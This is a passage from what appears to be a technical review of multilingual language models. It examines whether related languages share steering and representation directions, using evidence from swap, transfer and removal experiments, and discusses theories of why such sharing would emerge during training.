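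The evidence for the nearest language's vector is much weaker. It beat the random vectors by 1.16 points, or about 12 answers out of 1,008, with an interval of −1.0 to 3.3 points by the same calculation. It beat the farthest language's vector by 15 answers, but 12 of those came from two swaps, the French vector on German and the Catalan vector on Swahili. French and German belong to different subfamilies, and Catalan and Swahili are unrelated.

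"Nearest" means the smallest cosine distance at layer 10. Only the four Romance languages received a vector from their own subfamily. Bengali received the Thai vector, and Russian received the Spanish one. Basque, which has no known relatives, received the Swahili vector and did slightly worse with it than with no steering.

For Galician, Spanish, Catalan and French, the average gain over no steering was 5.4 points with the language's own vector, 1.8 with a relative's, 1.2 with the farthest language's and 0.5 with a random one. This order would be expected if related languages shared a useful part of their vectors, but the relative's vector beat the farthest language's by only two answers out of 336. Switching from the farthest language's vector to the relative's gained three answers in Galician, lost one in Spanish, and left the totals for Catalan and French unchanged.

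Kirtane and Huang point out that the Catalan vector worked almost as well on Galician (71.43%) as Galician's own (73.81%). But the Galician vector left Catalan at its unsteered accuracy of 64.29%, while Catalan's own vector raised it to 69.05%. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't explain the difference. The cause may be chance, or the selection procedure, which applies no steering if no setting improves accuracy on the validation problems.

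The size of the Romance gains also doesn't fit a simple account of sharing. In the FLORES-200 tree, the Romance directions joined at cosine distances below 0.09, so a proportional effect would give a relative's vector more than 90% of the full gain, or about 4.9 points. The actual gain was a third of the full gain. If this result is reliable, most of the benefit would come from what is specific to each language rather than what the family shares. However, the gap is only 12 answers, and the vectors in this test came from maths problems instead of FLORES-200.

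Kirtane and Huang measure every direction from English, so even unrelated languages' vectors should share a component pointing away from English. The farthest vectors did no better than the random ones, which suggests that this shared component did not help with the maths.

The swap supports the claim that language vectors affect how well the model solves problems, and that the right language's vector works best. It doesn't show that the model uses a component shared by a language family. The same design could test this better, because 12 languages allow 132 swaps, of which 12 are within Romance. Comparing those 12 with the other 120, after adjusting for languages that respond strongly to any vector, would use much more of the data. Recording the language of each answer would also help, since maths accuracy is an indirect measure of whether a language direction works.

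### One learned vector for several languages

Mahmoud, Semage and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering*, trained steering vectors instead of averaging hidden states. Each vector v shifts one language towards English at a single layer, and they tried two training objectives. The first makes the hidden state of a text as close as possible to that of its English translation:

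loss = |h(text) + v − h(English translation)|²

The best v for this objective is the difference between the two language means, for the reason Im and Li gave. A fully trained v would therefore be a language direction with its sign reversed. But the learning rate was 10⁻⁸, so training may have stopped well short of this optimum.

The second objective, called BiPO, uses answers instead of hidden states. For each question there is an English answer E and an answer O in the other language:

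loss = −log σ( dβ [ log (π(E | h + dv) / π(E | h)) − log (π(O | h + dv) / π(O | h)) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model gives an answer, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant, 0.1. The sign d is +1 or −1 at random. Training adjusts v so that adding it favours the English answer when d is +1, and subtracting it favours the other answer when d is −1.

Both objectives raised accuracy on MGSM, averaged over about ten languages. On Aya23-8B, a multilingual model, accuracy rose from 32.6% to 38.6% with BiPO and to 35.7% with the first objective. On Llama-2 7B, it rose from 19.6% to 22.9% with BiPO and to 22.8% with the first objective.

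Mahmoud and colleagues then applied one language's vector to another language and concluded that structurally similar languages can share a vector. They define structural similarity broadly, including ancestry, geography, grammar and sounds. They report six transfers: Spanish to German, German to Spanish, Japanese to Chinese, Chinese to Japanese, French to Spanish, and Russian to Spanish. Transfer worked better between languages with more similar hidden states.

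Only the transfer from French to Spanish is within a subfamily, and Japanese and Chinese are unrelated. The researchers also chose the pairs for their similar hidden states and didn't compare the borrowed vectors with random ones. The result suggests that a vector can work outside the language it came from, but it is little evidence about whether language family matters.

In another experiment, they aligned languages with French, Spanish or German instead of English, and the results show why a random comparison is needed. On Llama-2, the average for Russian, Japanese and Chinese rose from 17.5% to 21.9% with English as the target, and to between 20.4% and 20.7% with each of the others, so most of the gain didn't depend on which of the four languages the vector pointed to. On Aya, the average rose from 29.2% to 36.3% with English and stayed at 29.2% with the other three.

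They also added the vectors to English prompts and report that vectors from more distant languages did more harm, especially in Llama-2. Some figures fit this, since English accuracy fell from 32.0% to 31.6% with the Spanish vector and to 24.8% with the Japanese one. However, it was 30.8% with the Bengali vector and 26.8% with the German one, although German is much closer to English.

### Directions for content

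A direction can also work across languages without encoding which language the text is in. In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) computed directions for metaphor, idiom, irony and sarcasm in English, Chinese, Bengali, Spanish, Italian and German. They subtracted the mean hidden state of literal sentences from that of figurative sentences in the same language, which cancels whatever identifies the language.

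They then asked four models to continue literal image captions while adding a direction from another language. Across 408 combinations of model, languages and figure, the share of outputs with the intended figure of speech rose from 12.1% to 20.4%. Another language model judged the outputs and agreed with a human annotator on 93.5% of a sample of 800.

The gains depended heavily on the receiving language. In Qwen3-8B, German gained between 14.3 and 26.3 points from each of the other languages' directions, including Chinese and Bengali, but only 12.4 from its own. Bengali directions added 18.9 points on average to other languages, while Bengali gained nothing from theirs. These differences could easily look like a family effect in a small sample that happened to pair responsive languages with their relatives.

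The study's most useful contribution to the question of families is a way of splitting a vector. Liu and colleagues averaged the directions from the other languages and scaled the result to length 1. Call this m, and call the language's own direction v. They then removed the part of v that lies along m, scaled the remainder back to length 1, and steered with v, m and the remainder separately. These are the percentages of outputs with the intended figure for two languages in Qwen3-32B:

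| Language | No steering | Own direction | Other languages' average | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.6 | 25.6 | 31.5 | 12.4 |
| Chinese | 14.6 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 23.7 |

In English, almost all of the direction's effect comes from the part it shares with other languages. In Chinese, the remainder left after removing the shared part also works well. Across the 24 combinations of model and language, the average of the other languages' directions did at least as well as the language's own direction in 15, and the remainder did worse than the language's own direction in all 24.

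The rescaling makes this a fairly strong result. If 0.8 of the length of v lies along m, the remainder has length 0.6, and scaling it back to 1 makes it 1.67 times as strong as it was inside v. The rescaled remainder still did worse. The literal sentences were image captions, so part of the shared direction may separate captions from other kinds of writing. However, average gains remained positive when literal examples from the figurative datasets replaced the captions.

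The same split would work for language directions. Researchers could try to steer English prompts towards Portuguese with each of three vectors separately. The first would be the average of the Spanish, French and Italian vectors, the second the average of three unrelated languages' vectors, and the third what remains of the Portuguese vector after removing the part it shares with the other Romance languages. Both averages contain the step away from English, so the difference between their effects would reflect what the Romance languages share beyond that step. The Portuguese remainder would have lost most of the step away from English when the shared part was removed.

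### Whether closeness predicts transfer

The correlation between tree scores and XNLI accuracy was measured across eight models. Researchers had earlier studied whether, within one model, a skill learned in one language carries over better to languages with similar hidden states. In *Correlations between Multilingual Language Model Geometry and Crosslingual Transfer Performance*, Shah, Chandak and colleagues (2024) tested four measures of distance in three models, on labelling parts of speech and finding names in text. Each measure correlated moderately with transfer or not at all, and the results varied with the model, layer and task. How easily two languages could be told apart predicted transfer reasonably well, but the geometry as a whole did not predict it consistently.

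Newer evidence is mixed. *Interference Matrix* (2025) measures how much worse a model performs in one language when it also handles another. Languages with the same script interfered less with each other, but the pattern for language families was less clear. Interference was also asymmetric, which a symmetric measure such as cosine similarity can't capture. Welsh, for example, interfered little with other languages, but they lowered the model's performance in Welsh.

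Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, compared measurement and intervention in the same model, XGLM-1.7B, using 17 languages. For each language, he trained a probe to tell correct subject–verb agreement from incorrect. A probe trained on one language worked less well on another the more their grammars differed, with a correlation of −0.66. But the probes for Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic, four of the five most distant languages in the sample, did no better than chance even on their own languages. Without these four, the correlation was −0.47.

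Rahbar then added each probe's direction while the model read sentences in other languages. Compared with random directions, a language's own direction increased the model's preference for the grammatical sentence by 6.21 on a natural-log scale, which multiplies the odds by about 500. Another language's direction increased it by 2.85, a factor of about 17. The directions therefore work across languages, but their effect showed no clear trend with the distance between languages. The correlation was −0.22, with p = 0.0006 if the 272 ordered language pairs are treated as independent and p = 0.155 if the 17 languages are the units of analysis.

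This is another direction for content, and grammatical distance isn't the same as family. Still, the measured similarity fell clearly with distance while the effect of steering in the same model did not, so similarity may not predict the effect of steering. With 17 languages, a modest trend in that effect could have gone undetected.

Two studies of individual neurons give more support to the idea that relatedness matters. In *Language Arithmetics* (2025), activating neurons specific to Romance or Germanic languages consistently but modestly improved performance in other languages of the same family on four tasks. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) found that such neurons overlap between Indonesian and Malay and among Italian, French and Portuguese, so activating the French neurons may directly activate some of the Italian ones. But the neurons for Chinese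 and Japanese, which are unrelated languages, also overlapped, so shared characters could have a similar effect to relatedness.

*A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) examined models that learned a second language after a first. Switching off attention units took away helpful influence from a similar first language and reduced harmful influence from a distant one, so the effect varied with the distance between the two languages. Switching off feed-forward units showed no significant trend with distance. Interventions can therefore reveal effects that depend on relatedness, although this study removed units instead of language directions.

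### Which wrong language appears

Failed steering could provide more direct evidence. Suppose the family part makes the model write in a Romance language and the language's own part determines which one. If steering towards Portuguese gets only the family part right, the output should be in Spanish or Italian. Likewise, failed steering towards Norwegian should often produce Danish, and failed steering towards Slovak should often produce Czech.

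Published results rarely break failures down by language. *CLaS-Bench* reports scores of 92.3 for Czech and 77.7 for Slovak with the difference of means, but doesn't include this breakdown. Some of the failed Slovak outputs could be in Czech, but they could equally be in English, or be irrelevant answers in Slovak.

*Translation Heads* (2026) separates attention heads (parallel parts of an attention block) that help the model translate from heads that set the output language. When steering used only the translation heads, Gemma 3 12B often translated English sentences correctly but into the wrong language. The intended language was French, and the few example outputs included Spanish, a relative of French, as well as Chinese.

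When an intervention changes a model's output language, the new language tends to be English. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) used steering to make text more or less formal in nine languages, and about 10% of the outputs changed language, overwhelmingly to English. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025), switching off 1,000 neurons that help Llama 3 8B move into the output language often produced gibberish, but some answers were coherent and in another language, such as English.

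These switches to English don't rule out a part of the language signal that related languages share. English dominates the training data of most models, so a model may switch to it whenever the language signal becomes weak, even if a related language is the next most likely output. An intervention that damages both the shared part and the part specific to one language also leaves nothing to favor a related language.

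A confusion table would be more informative, with a row for each intended language and a column for each language produced. Researchers could then compare how often Danish appears in failed attempts at Norwegian and at Thai, which would account for the model producing some languages often whatever the target. Native speakers should check a sample, because automatic classifiers can confuse Danish with Norwegian, and those errors would look like the predicted effect.

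### Removing the family direction

Neither these experiments nor the log-odds shifts that Marinov and colleagues measured isolate the part of a language direction that is shared within a language family. A stronger test would remove only that part and compare the effects on related and unrelated languages.

Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues show in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) that removal experiments are hard to interpret. They estimated subspaces that separate 11 languages in four models and removed them from the hidden states. In three of the models, removing ten directions at a middle layer reduced the accuracy of a probe trained beforehand to between 24% and 36%. But its accuracy also fell a lot when they instead removed the directions of greatest variation, which they had found without language labels. A new probe trained after the removal still identified the language more than 99.7% of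 the time.

Language information is highly redundant in the hidden states. If removing a Romance direction had no effect on Portuguese, the model might still be using other signs of Romance. A drop in the accuracy of a probe trained before the removal would also be weak evidence that the model uses the direction, so the test has to measure the model's output.

Even the output can mislead. Punglia and colleagues weakened language subspaces in Qwen2.5-7B while it solved MGSM problems:

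| Setting | Correct (%) | In the right language (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 62.80 | 99.82 | 62.62 |
| Ten directions, half removed | 65.75 | 80.58 | 53.82 |
| One direction, fully removed | 64.47 | 99.31 | 64.22 |

The second row had the highest accuracy of the 37 settings tested, but the model achieved it partly by answering in another language. The third row had the best combined score. Its gain of 1.6 points is small, and picking the best of 37 settings probably exaggerates it. Switching the worked examples and answer cue to English, without changing the hidden states, had a similar side effect. In GLM-Z1-9B, this raised accuracy by 6.5 points but lowered the share of answers in the right language by 77 points.

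The method of removal matters as well. Wong and colleagues removed language-specific features by setting the hidden state's coordinate along a direction f, of length 1, to zero:

x′ = x − (f · x) f

Zero isn't necessarily a neutral value. Suppose that the coordinate along the Romance direction averages 5 for Romance languages and 2 for others. Setting it to zero moves Romance text by 5 and other text by 2, and leaves both outside their usual range. Setting it to 2 makes Romance text look like other text along this direction and hardly affects the others:

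x′ = x − (f · x − 2) f

*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) tests bilingual models with a third method, which removes the variation along chosen directions but keeps each language's mean. This suits directions that carry the answer to a problem. It would not work for a family direction, which is a difference between means and so would not be removed.

For Portuguese, the test could go like this:

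1. Compute language means from parallel text at every layer, and subtract an average that gives each family equal weight.
2. Average the directions for Spanish, French, Italian and Romanian, leaving Portuguese out. This gives the Romance direction f.
3. While the model reads and writes Portuguese, set the coordinate along f to the average for languages outside the family. Do this at every layer from the chosen one onwards, so that later layers can't simply restore it.
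4. Record how much worse the model predicts Portuguese text, how often it still answers in Portuguese, and which language replaces it.
5. Repeat the test for each of the other Romance languages, leaving that language out of the average, and for unrelated languages with similar amounts of training data and the same script.

A larger effect on Portuguese than on Finnish would not be enough to show that the direction has a special role. Finnish starts close to the value in step 3, so the intervention barely moves it and would do less damage anyway. Researchers should therefore also move Portuguese by the same distance in random directions, and along a "false family" direction averaged from four unrelated languages. Moving Finnish by the same distance along f would show whether every language is sensitive to changes in that direction. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* adds another useful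 control, removing a subspace taken from a separately trained model.

The companion experiment keeps the family part and removes what Portuguese adds. If the decomposition describes how the model works, the two removals should have different effects. Removing the family part should make the model worse at every Romance language, and its wrong outputs should often be in non-Romance languages. If only the Portuguese part is removed, the other Romance languages should be mostly unaffected, and the model should tend to produce Spanish or another related language in place of Portuguese.

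*Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast for facts. Removing a subspace of the model's weights shared by all the languages made the model forget a fact in every language, while removing the part specific to one language had a much more selective effect. The experiment concerned content and changed weights rather than hidden states, but it shows that comparing two removals can separate a shared part from language-specific ones.

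The test needs several language families, because anything unusual about Romance would affect all its members. Each family should count as one data point, since results from related languages such as Spanish and Portuguese are not independent. If the family direction had no special effect, the chance that all of six families would show a larger effect than their controls would be 1/2⁶, or about 0.016.

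## Explaining why related languages come to share directions

Languages in a multilingual model can share meaning or part of their identity, and neither kind of sharing implies the other. They share meaning if the model represents "The cat is asleep" and its Spanish and Japanese translations in the same way apart from the signal that marks the language. Spanish and Portuguese share part of their identity if their language signals point in similar directions. Taking differences of means on parallel text cancels the content, so shared meaning can't by itself make two language directions similar.

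Most research on causes concerns shared meaning. It explains less about shared identity than it might seem to.

### Four possible causes

- Shared word pieces receive the same updates. A token such as "de" has one starting vector, and both Spanish and Portuguese sentences change it during training. If this is the main cause, similarity should follow token overlap.
- Similar sentences call for similar computation. Spanish and Portuguese both require articles to agree with nouns, so the same processing helps in both. Similarity should then follow grammar, survive separate vocabularies and grow as the model improves.
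- Limited capacity rewards reuse. A model with too few parameters to learn every language separately has to use some of them for several languages. Sharing should increase during training and be weaker in larger models.
- Language is an easy signal to learn early. Recognising Japanese text rules out most of the vocabulary as the next token, long before the model understands the text. Language signals should therefore appear early, with the broadest distinctions first.

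These causes can operate together, and each would give Spanish and Portuguese similar directions. To tell the causes apart, researchers have to remove or vary one at a time.

### Models that share nothing

Training a separate model for each language removes both shared tokens and shared parameters. *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* (2019) found that a linear map could align BERT models trained on different languages, and that the alignment worked better for closely related languages. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to models that predict the next word. It compared nine languages using Goldfish, a set of small models each trained on one language.

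The similarity measure, CKA, measures how far sentences that are close together in one model have translations that are close together in the other. On FLORES-200, it averaged 0.78 for correctly matched translations and 0.17 when the sentences were shuffled. CKA rose steadily as the training text increased from 5 to 1,000 megabytes per language. It was also higher for languages with similar grammar. Its rank correlation was −0.64 with grammatical distance and −0.37 with distance in the family tree. Closely related languages tend to have similar grammar, and the 36 pairs come from only nine languages, so it is uncertain which distance is more strongly correlated with CKA.

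The researchers then looked for a rotation W that would turn one model's hidden states X into the other's hidden states Y for the same sentences:

minimise |XW − Y|², with WᵀW = I

The condition restricts the linear map to rotations and reflections, which preserve all lengths and angles. After the rotation, the nearest hidden state in the other language belonged to the correct translation for 88.7% of test sentences, up from 0.2%. A more flexible linear map reached 81.4%.

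The rotation also transferred facts between models. In one test, the English model was given a prompt about a country's capital, and the German model was given a prompt about a different country. Zhou and colleagues rotated the English model's hidden states for the country's name and substituted them into the German model. This made the English prompt's capital more likely in 85% of cases, compared with 98% when the replacement came from the German model itself and about 50% for random vectors. They describe this effect as flipping the prediction, but their measure counts any increase in probability, even if the answer stays the same.

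A "monolingual" training set can contain some text in other languages. In samples of the training text for the eight non-English languages, however, at most 0.1% of the lines were English, which is probably too little to explain the result. Models can therefore arrange meanings similarly without shared vocabulary or joint training.

This doesn't show that either is unnecessary for shared language directions. CKA subtracts each language's mean before comparing, so it discards the information that defines a language direction. Separate models also have no common axes. Rotating the Portuguese model's hidden states and adjusting its weights to match would leave its behaviour unchanged, but could give the cosine between its mean and the Spanish model's mean almost any value. Two languages can share a direction only if something gives them common coordinates, and joint training is the obvious candidate.

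### A hierarchy of hidden variables

Why would separate models arrange meanings in the same way? Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, propose that languages differ mostly on the surface and have the same abstract structure underneath. They tested this with artificial languages, which generate sentences as follows:

1. Choose one of 16 symbols for the top of a tree.
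2. Replace it with a pair of symbols, chosen from the four pairs that the rules allow for it.
3. Do the same with each new symbol until there have been four rounds of replacement.

The result is a 16-token sentence with 15 hidden symbols above it. Each allowed pair has only one possible parent, so someone who knows the rules can work out the hidden symbols from the tokens.

Two languages use the same rules in the upper levels and different rules and symbols in the lower ones. To make a translation pair, the researchers generate the upper part once and finish it separately in each language. In setting (3,1), the languages share three levels of rules and differ in one. The other two settings, (2,2) and (1,3), represent increasingly distant languages.

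The best way to predict the next token is an algorithm called belief propagation. It first works upwards, estimating each hidden symbol from the symbols below it. The score for a parent b is

u(b) = Σ u(a₁) u(a₂), summed over the pairs (a₁, a₂) that b allows

It then works down to the next token, using the estimates from the upper levels to narrow the options. With four levels, this takes three steps up and four down. Doshi and colleagues built a theoretical network with one layer per step. Each layer also keeps the earlier estimates that later steps need.

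The third layer has estimates for three levels of hidden symbols. How many of these levels the languages share depends on the setting:

| Setting | Hidden symbols shared by a translation pair | Shared levels among the three in layer 3 |
|---|---|---|
| (3,1) | 15 of 15 | 3 |
| (2,2) | 7 of 15 | 2 |
| (1,3) | 3 of 15 | 1 |

This is why similarity in the middle layers rises with the number of shared levels. Similarity falls towards the input and output because the calculations there depend on each language's own rules. Eight-layer transformers trained on these languages showed the same pattern, whether one model learned both languages or each language had its own model. Similarity was measured by finding each sentence's nearest neighbour in one language and checking how highly the same neighbour ranked in the other.

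The theory also explains why similarity is lower for languages with little training text. A transformer learns the rules from the bottom up, and in the (2,2) setting the two lowest levels of rules are specific to each language. If the model is trained on too little of a language to learn those rules, it can't infer the shared symbols above them, so it can't represent the shared meaning. When Doshi and colleagues increased one language's share of a fixed amount of text, its similarity to the other language rose.

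Not all evidence shows a peak in the middle layers. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that the arrangement of colour words was most similar across languages at the input, with average CKA values of 0.61–0.71, and fell to 0.29–0.56 by the last layer. Colour words may need little of the sentence-level processing that the theory describes, and some share word pieces across languages. Doshi and colleagues also used a different measure, which compares only near neighbours, while CKA compares the whole arrangement.

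### The same shape in different directions

Two languages can have similar geometry without sharing directions, as the theoretical network shows. It stores an estimate m as (m, 0) for input in language A and as (0, m) for input in language B. The distances between sentences are identical in the two languages, but every A vector is at right angles to every B vector. This is true in all three settings, so even very similar languages have perpendicular means in this network.

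To test for common directions in trained transformers, the researchers fitted a linear probe for a shared hidden symbol on language A and applied it to language B. When the training data had no mixed-language sentences, the probe transferred poorly regardless of the amount of text. When a fraction ε of the phrases in each sentence were replaced with their translations, the probe transferred once the amount of training text passed a threshold proportional to 1/ε, so a tenth as much mixing required ten times as much text.

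In the vocabulary experiments by Kallini and colleagues, shared tokens may help partly by connecting the two languages' coordinates, as mixed sentences do in the theory. Giving the second language its own token numbers also renumbers any English words in its text, which removes most of the mixed-language signal. On XNLI, accuracy in Arabic was 61.1% when the only tokens Arabic shared with English had similar meanings, 49.4% when they had different meanings, and 32.9% with no shared tokens. Many of the tokens with similar meanings were English words inside Arabic text.

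The 2019 BERT study found that a jointly trained model could develop a common space without any shared vocabulary, as long as the languages shared some layers. This seems to conflict with the results for the artificial languages, which needed mixed text. Real languages have more in common than these artificial ones, including word order and the relative frequency of many words, and that may be enough to align some directions.

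The theory covers only two languages at a time, so it doesn't model family trees. The two languages have no symbols in common at the lower levels, which leaves out cognates and shared scripts. The theory explains shared meaning, and why close languages share more of it, but not why the directions that identify those languages are similar.

### When a model keeps two languages apart

Even a jointly trained model may represent the same fact separately in each language. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) studied when this happens by training transformers with about 2 million parameters on invented facts, such as where a person was born. Each of the two "languages" was a set of sentence templates made of random tokens, but names, cities and years were the same in both.

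Some facts appeared in both languages and others in only one. All the models learned to recall facts in the language in which they had seen them, with over 99% accuracy. When asked in the other language, they ranged from 40% to 100%. The difference depended on whether a model had unified its representations early in training, which the researchers measured with

unification = average of (similarity across languages / similarity within a language)

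The score for a fact is the similarity between sentences about it in different languages, divided by the similarity between sentences about it in the same language. If sentences about Alice's birthplace have a cosine of 0.45 across languages and 0.9 within a language, the score is 0.5. The scores had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy across languages.

One of the two properties of the data that determined whether the representations unified was informativeness, which is how much the language reveals about the answer. Suppose that two cities are equally common overall, but one makes up 80% of the answers in the first language and 20% in the second. Identifying the city takes 1 bit of information without knowing the language and 0.72 bits on average with it. A model that hasn't yet learned any individual facts can therefore reduce its errors by keeping track of the language.

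Blum and colleagues tested this by adding new facts, each in one language only. More facts transferred when the additions made every answer equally common in both languages, and fewer when they increased the existing imbalance. The amount of parallel text was the same in both cases.

Extractability is how easy it is to tell which language a text is in. With whole words as tokens, almost every token identified the language. Splitting the text into lowercase letters, which both languages shared, made the language harder to identify, and transfer improved. Writing one language's templates in capitals made the languages easy to tell apart again, and transfer got worse, although the tokeniser and the facts were the same.

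This could explain why script matters so much for factual knowledge. In *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026), accuracy was 13% lower for languages that didn't share a script. But the study suggests that extra training that takes little compute could close much of the gap, so the models may already have many of these facts and fail to retrieve them. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) found very little transfer from English to Persian after removing all mentions of the facts' subjects from the Persian text. Both languages are Indo-European, so a distant family relationship was not enough for much factual knowledge to transfer.

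In four recent models, Blum and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.69 between vocabulary overlap with English and the consistency of factual answers. The relationship varied much more for other source languages. Overlap explained 99.5% of the variation in accuracy for facts from French but less than 1% for facts from Japanese or Chinese.

These experiments help explain when languages share facts and why a language signal can become prominent. Because they involve only two languages, they can't show why two language signals would point in the same direction. One possible explanation is that a model has trouble telling Spanish from Portuguese early in training, so it first learns one feature for both and adds the difference later.

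### Does limited capacity force sharing?

In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) studied published training checkpoints of BLOOM, a family of multilingual models. For each of 200 concepts, such as "earthquake", they found the 500 neurons in the 560-million-parameter version that best indicated whether a sentence in each language contained the concept. By the end of training, any two languages shared about a sixth of these neurons. If the neurons were chosen at random, the overlap would be well under 1%.

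The four Dravidian languages in the sample (Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu) had similar concept neurons, which shared tokens can't easily explain because the languages use different scripts. Most of the overlap in concept neurons between languages was in the middle layers and developed late in training, as one would expect if the model first learned languages separately and then compressed them.

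But the study doesn't isolate the effect of capacity. A model that learned more about meaning over time would show the same trend, as the separately trained models did when trained on more text. The capacity explanation also predicts less sharing in a larger model, but the researchers found similar trends in a 7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM. That explanation could still be right if both models were too small for their training data. A better test would be to train models of many sizes on the same text and compare them at equal prediction error.

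One of their results does concern language identity. They set a concept's neurons to the values typical of Spanish text about that concept and let the model write freely. At 10,000 training steps, the model wrote mostly in Spanish but also quite often in Portuguese. By step 400,000, it wrote mostly in English, though still about the right concept. The Portuguese text suggests that the two languages share some signal of language identity early in training, before their concepts have fully merged. This evidence would be stronger if neurons chosen from Chinese text produced Portuguese much less often.

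### From shared meaning to shared identity

The hierarchical theory could produce a family direction if it included a tree of languages. Suppose that all languages share the top level of rules, Spanish and Portuguese also share a middle level, and each language has its own bottom level. A network that used one number for each set of rules might have these language means:

| | All languages | Romance | Japanese, middle | Spanish | Portuguese | Japanese, bottom |
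|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Portuguese | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Japanese | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The Spanish and Portuguese means have a cosine of 0.67 with each other, and each has a cosine of 0.33 with the Japanese mean. The Romance column represents what the family contributes, and the Spanish and Portuguese columns represent what each language adds. This explanation works only if the model uses the same coordinates for the family level in both languages, which may require shared tokens or mixed text. Nobody has yet tested this extension.

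Work on word meanings suggests why the family part might be learned first. Nava and Wyart (2026) note in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* that words closer together in a hierarchy of concepts appear together more often. They prove that if co-occurrence falls steadily with distance in the tree, the strongest directions separate broad branches such as plants and animals, and weaker ones separate narrower branches such as birds and fish. They found this pattern in simple word vectors and in the output-word vectors of Gemma 2B.

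The same mathematics applies to any similarities that follow a tree. Suppose that two Romance and two Slavic languages each have a similarity of 1 with themselves, 0.6 with their relative and 0.2 with the other two. The strength of the axis that separates the families is

1 + 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.2

The axis that separates the two Romance languages has a strength of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Blum and colleagues cite earlier theory in which networks first learn the features that explain the most variation. Under that theory, a model would learn to separate Romance from Slavic before it separated Spanish from Portuguese, which would fit the early appearance of family structure in Pythia.

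However, this assumes the similarities that it needs to explain. Nava and Wyart measure how strongly two words are associated with

M = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability that the words appear near each other, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate probabilities. A word found only in Spanish and one found only in Portuguese almost never appear together, so M is close to −2. It is also close to −2 for a Spanish word and a Japanese one. In these statistics, Spanish is closer to Portuguese only because of tokens that both languages use, or text that mixes them. Transformers also learn longer patterns, which might connect related languages without shared tokens.

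Researchers could separate these causes by training small transformers on four artificial languages in two families. They would independently vary the shared middle-level rules, the shared tokens, the amount of mixed text and the size of the model. At each checkpoint, they would compute each language's mean hidden state, subtract the average of these means and compare the results. If shared rules are enough, the directions within a family should align even with separate vocabularies and no mixed text. If the rules matter only when something connects the languages' coordinates, the directions should align only with shared tokens or mixed text, though the languages could still share the geometry of their meanings without that alignment.
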